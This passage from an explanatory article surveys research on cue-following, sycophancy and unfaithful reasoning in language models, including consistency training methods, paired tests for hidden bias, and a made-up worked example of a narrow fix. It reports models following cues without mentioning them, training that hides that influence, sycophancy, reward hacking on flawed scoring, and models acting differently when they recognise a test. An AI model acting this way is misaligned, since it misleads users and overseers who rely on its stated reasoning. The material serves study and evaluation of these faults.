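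Consistency training checks behaviour with and without the cue, but some versions also control the wording of the reply. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in BCT, which trains a model to reproduce its uncued reply when the cue is present. Because an uncued reply can't mention a cue that wasn't in the prompt, BCT penalises any mention of the cue, including an honest statement that it affected the answer.

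RMCT, which Imran and colleagues introduced, matches only how often the model chooses the cued option, so it doesn't penalize the model for mentioning the cue in its reasoning. It also doesn't need a clean prompt. A developer who can't remove a cue can instead train the model to choose an option equally often across several versions of the prompt.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B on questions that came with an argument for a wrong option. This time both models reasoned before answering. The test used much harder questions, with the trained cue and five others. In the table, "mentions" refers to replies in which adding the cue switched the answer to the cued option.

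| | BCT | RMCT |
|---|---|---|
| Following the trained cue | Fell on both models | Fell on both models, but less |
| Following other cues | Fell on Llama, no clear change on GPT-OSS | Fell on both models |
| Mentions of the trained cue | Fell on both models | Fell on GPT-OSS only |
| Mentions of other cues | Fell on both models | No clear change on Llama, rose on GPT-OSS |

BCT taught the models to stop mentioning cues, including kinds of cue not in the training data. Control models trained on uncued prompts with the same kind of target kept mentioning cues about as often as before, so the drop came from matching cued replies to uncued ones and not from fine-tuning in general.

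Some of the switched answers probably happened by chance, because the questions were so hard that the models often guessed. If training reduces real cue following, chance switches make up a larger share of the remaining switches, and there is no reason for their explanations to mention the cue. This could exaggerate the drop in mentions, but it can't explain the whole difference between the methods. On Llama, both methods reduced following of the other cues equally, but only BCT reduced mentions of them.

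A formula from Gema and colleagues shows how a partial fix can leave more hidden influence than before. If f is the share of answers that follow a cue and v is the share of those whose reasoning records it, the share that follow it without a record is

f(1 − v).

Suppose a model follows a cue in 40% of its answers and mentions this in its reasoning in 60% of those cases, so 16% of all answers follow the cue silently. If training halves cue following to 20% of answers, but the model now mentions the cue in only 10% of those cases, the silent share rises to 18%. A test of cue following would show a large improvement, but a person reading the reasoning would miss more of the affected answers than before.

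Imran and colleagues warn that rewarding only answers can still indirectly change a model's reasoning, and GPT-OSS did mention the trained cue less often under RMCT. They suggest adding a reward for mentioning the cue. That would again reward what the model says, so it could learn to mention every cue it sees, whether or not the cue affected its answer.

### When the model is already sycophantic

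In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested what happens when a model's behaviour without the cue, which consistency training uses as its target, is already faulty. They made open models sycophantic with greatest-common-divisor problems like those Wichers and colleagues used, then applied the training.

A model can satisfy a test of consistency by behaving equally badly with and without the cue. ACT, which matches internal activations, raised the rate of sycophantic answers by an average of 18.8 percentage points and lowered it in only two of 20 runs. BCT raised it by 10.0 points and lowered it in seven of 20 runs, a result that could be due to chance. The researchers think the rate rose because the models' replies to clean prompts were often sycophantic too, so training on them reinforced the behaviour.

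This is a serious problem mainly for models that already have the fault before training. In a comparison of Llama models, consistency training increased sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base models but changed it by only −0.2 in the instruction-tuned versions. Consistency training also doesn't entrench every fault. In models that had learned to exploit flaws in how a task was scored, ACT reduced the behaviour by 55.2 points and BCT by 48.5. Africa and Mani suggest that such exploits take many forms and are easily disrupted, whereas agreeing with the user is a stable behaviour.

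In models that had learned the ambiance cue from restaurant reviews, ACT increased the unwanted behaviour by 9.5 points on average and BCT reduced it by 13.2, but neither effect was consistent enough across runs to rule out chance.

### Five tests of a supposed fix

As a made-up example, suppose a developer has trained a model to ignore the sentence "I believe the answer is B" at the start of a prompt. Without a cue, the model correctly answers 100 of 200 new test questions. The correct-cue test uses the 100 questions the model got wrong and adds a cue naming the right option. The other tests use the 100 it got right and add a cue naming a wrong option.

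| Test | Example | Switches before training | Switches after training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading cue | "I believe the answer is B" before the question | 40 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 90% |
| Correct cue | The same sentence, when B is right | 50 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 80% |
| Cue reworded | "B looks right to me" | 40 of 100 | 26 of 100 | 35% |
| Cue moved | The original sentence after the options | 40 of 100 | 34 of 100 | 15% |
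| Stand-in | A user's worksheet with B circled | 40 of 100 | 38 of 100 | 5% |

The fix looks complete on the first test. Four switches remain, but Chua and Evans found that models switch answers on about 1% to 5% of questions because of randomness or small changes to the prompt, so these four might be unrelated to the cue.

In the second test, the model's rate of following misleading cues fell by 36 points, but its rate of following correct ones fell by 40, so the fix was not selective. A developer who wants the model to ignore all suggestions might accept this, but one who wants it to take corrections from users would not.

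The other three tests show how narrow the fix is. The model still follows the reworded cue on 26 questions, so part of what it learned was to ignore a particular sentence. Moving that sentence restores most of its influence, as happened with most of the consistency training that Gupta and colleagues tested. The worksheet contains no statement of belief, but the model can infer the same opinion from it. Training barely changed the worksheet's effect, and with only 100 questions, the drop from 40 to 38 could easily be chance.

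If the developer also reads the explanations and none mentions the user's opinion, this would seem to confirm the fix on the first test, where the model rarely follows the cue. But on the fourth test, up to 34 answers would have followed the cue without their explanations mentioning it.

Gupta and colleagues recommend testing correct and misleading cues on the same questions, because a model may be easier to sway on questions it finds hard. They also found that the answer implied by a model's first output token differed from its written answer on up to a fifth of prompts, so a test should score the full reply.

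One stand-in may not be enough either. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested gender bias in hiring with six sets of edits that changed details such as pronouns, first names or job titles. With four sets, Claude Sonnet 4 favoured women by 2.8 to 5.1 points and usually did not cite gender as a reason. With the other two, it cited gender too often for the researchers to count the bias as unmentioned. A test that used only one of those two sets would have missed the unmentioned bias.

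### Cues that nobody thought to vary

Testing pairs is useful because a model can't pass by describing itself well. Arcuschin and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed. In one pair, it explained its decisions by treating the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one application and as acceptable in the other. Either explanation would look reasonable alone, as did the hiring explanations that Karvonen and Marks examined.

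Someone has to choose what to vary in a paired test, so a developer who tests for religion will not discover that a model also favours applicants who speak Spanish. Arcuschin and colleagues partly automated this choice by having a language model read about 30 applications and suggest features that might affect the decision. For each feature, the language model wrote one version of the application that added or emphasised the feature and another that removed it. The system then tested whether decisions changed more often in one direction than the other, and kept features that the explanations cited in at most 30% of the changed decisions.

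Across seven models and three tasks, the search found known biases, such as those based on race and gender. It also found some that earlier manual studies had not covered, including preferences related to Spanish ability, English proficiency and formal writing. But it can test only what the language model suggests. The edits can also change more than intended or create unlikely combinations, so another model has to filter them.

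Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that varying one feature at a time misses decisions that depend on combinations, and that artificial edits can produce unrealistic cases, such as medically inconsistent patient records. They used pairs of similar cases from real datasets instead. One model answered the first case and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted how it would answer the second case, with and without seeing the explanation. If A₀ is their accuracy without the explanation and A₁ their accuracy with it, the explanation's value is

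(A₁ − A₀)/(1 − A₀).

For example, if the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it provides 9 of the 30 points available, a value of 0.30. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the values ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. A model's own explanations were also more useful than those written by other models that had given the same answer, so they contained some information about how that particular model would behave.

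However, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. It swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women, and only this second case showed that the stated principle had not determined the choice.

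The main weakness of paired tests is that they miss cues nobody thought to vary. A model's explanation can still help by mentioning such a cue, which a developer can then edit to see whether the answer changes. Explanations are less useful for this if training rewards those that omit cues, as the reward models in Ferreira and colleagues' experiments did.

Paired tests can also fail if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Gema and colleagues found remarks about being tested in fewer than 5% of replies for 11 of their 15 models, but in 14.1% of Kimi K2.6's replies when the user's message stated the preference directly. Prompts with an obviously planted opinion are easy to recognise as tests, so good results on them may not carry over to ordinary conversations.
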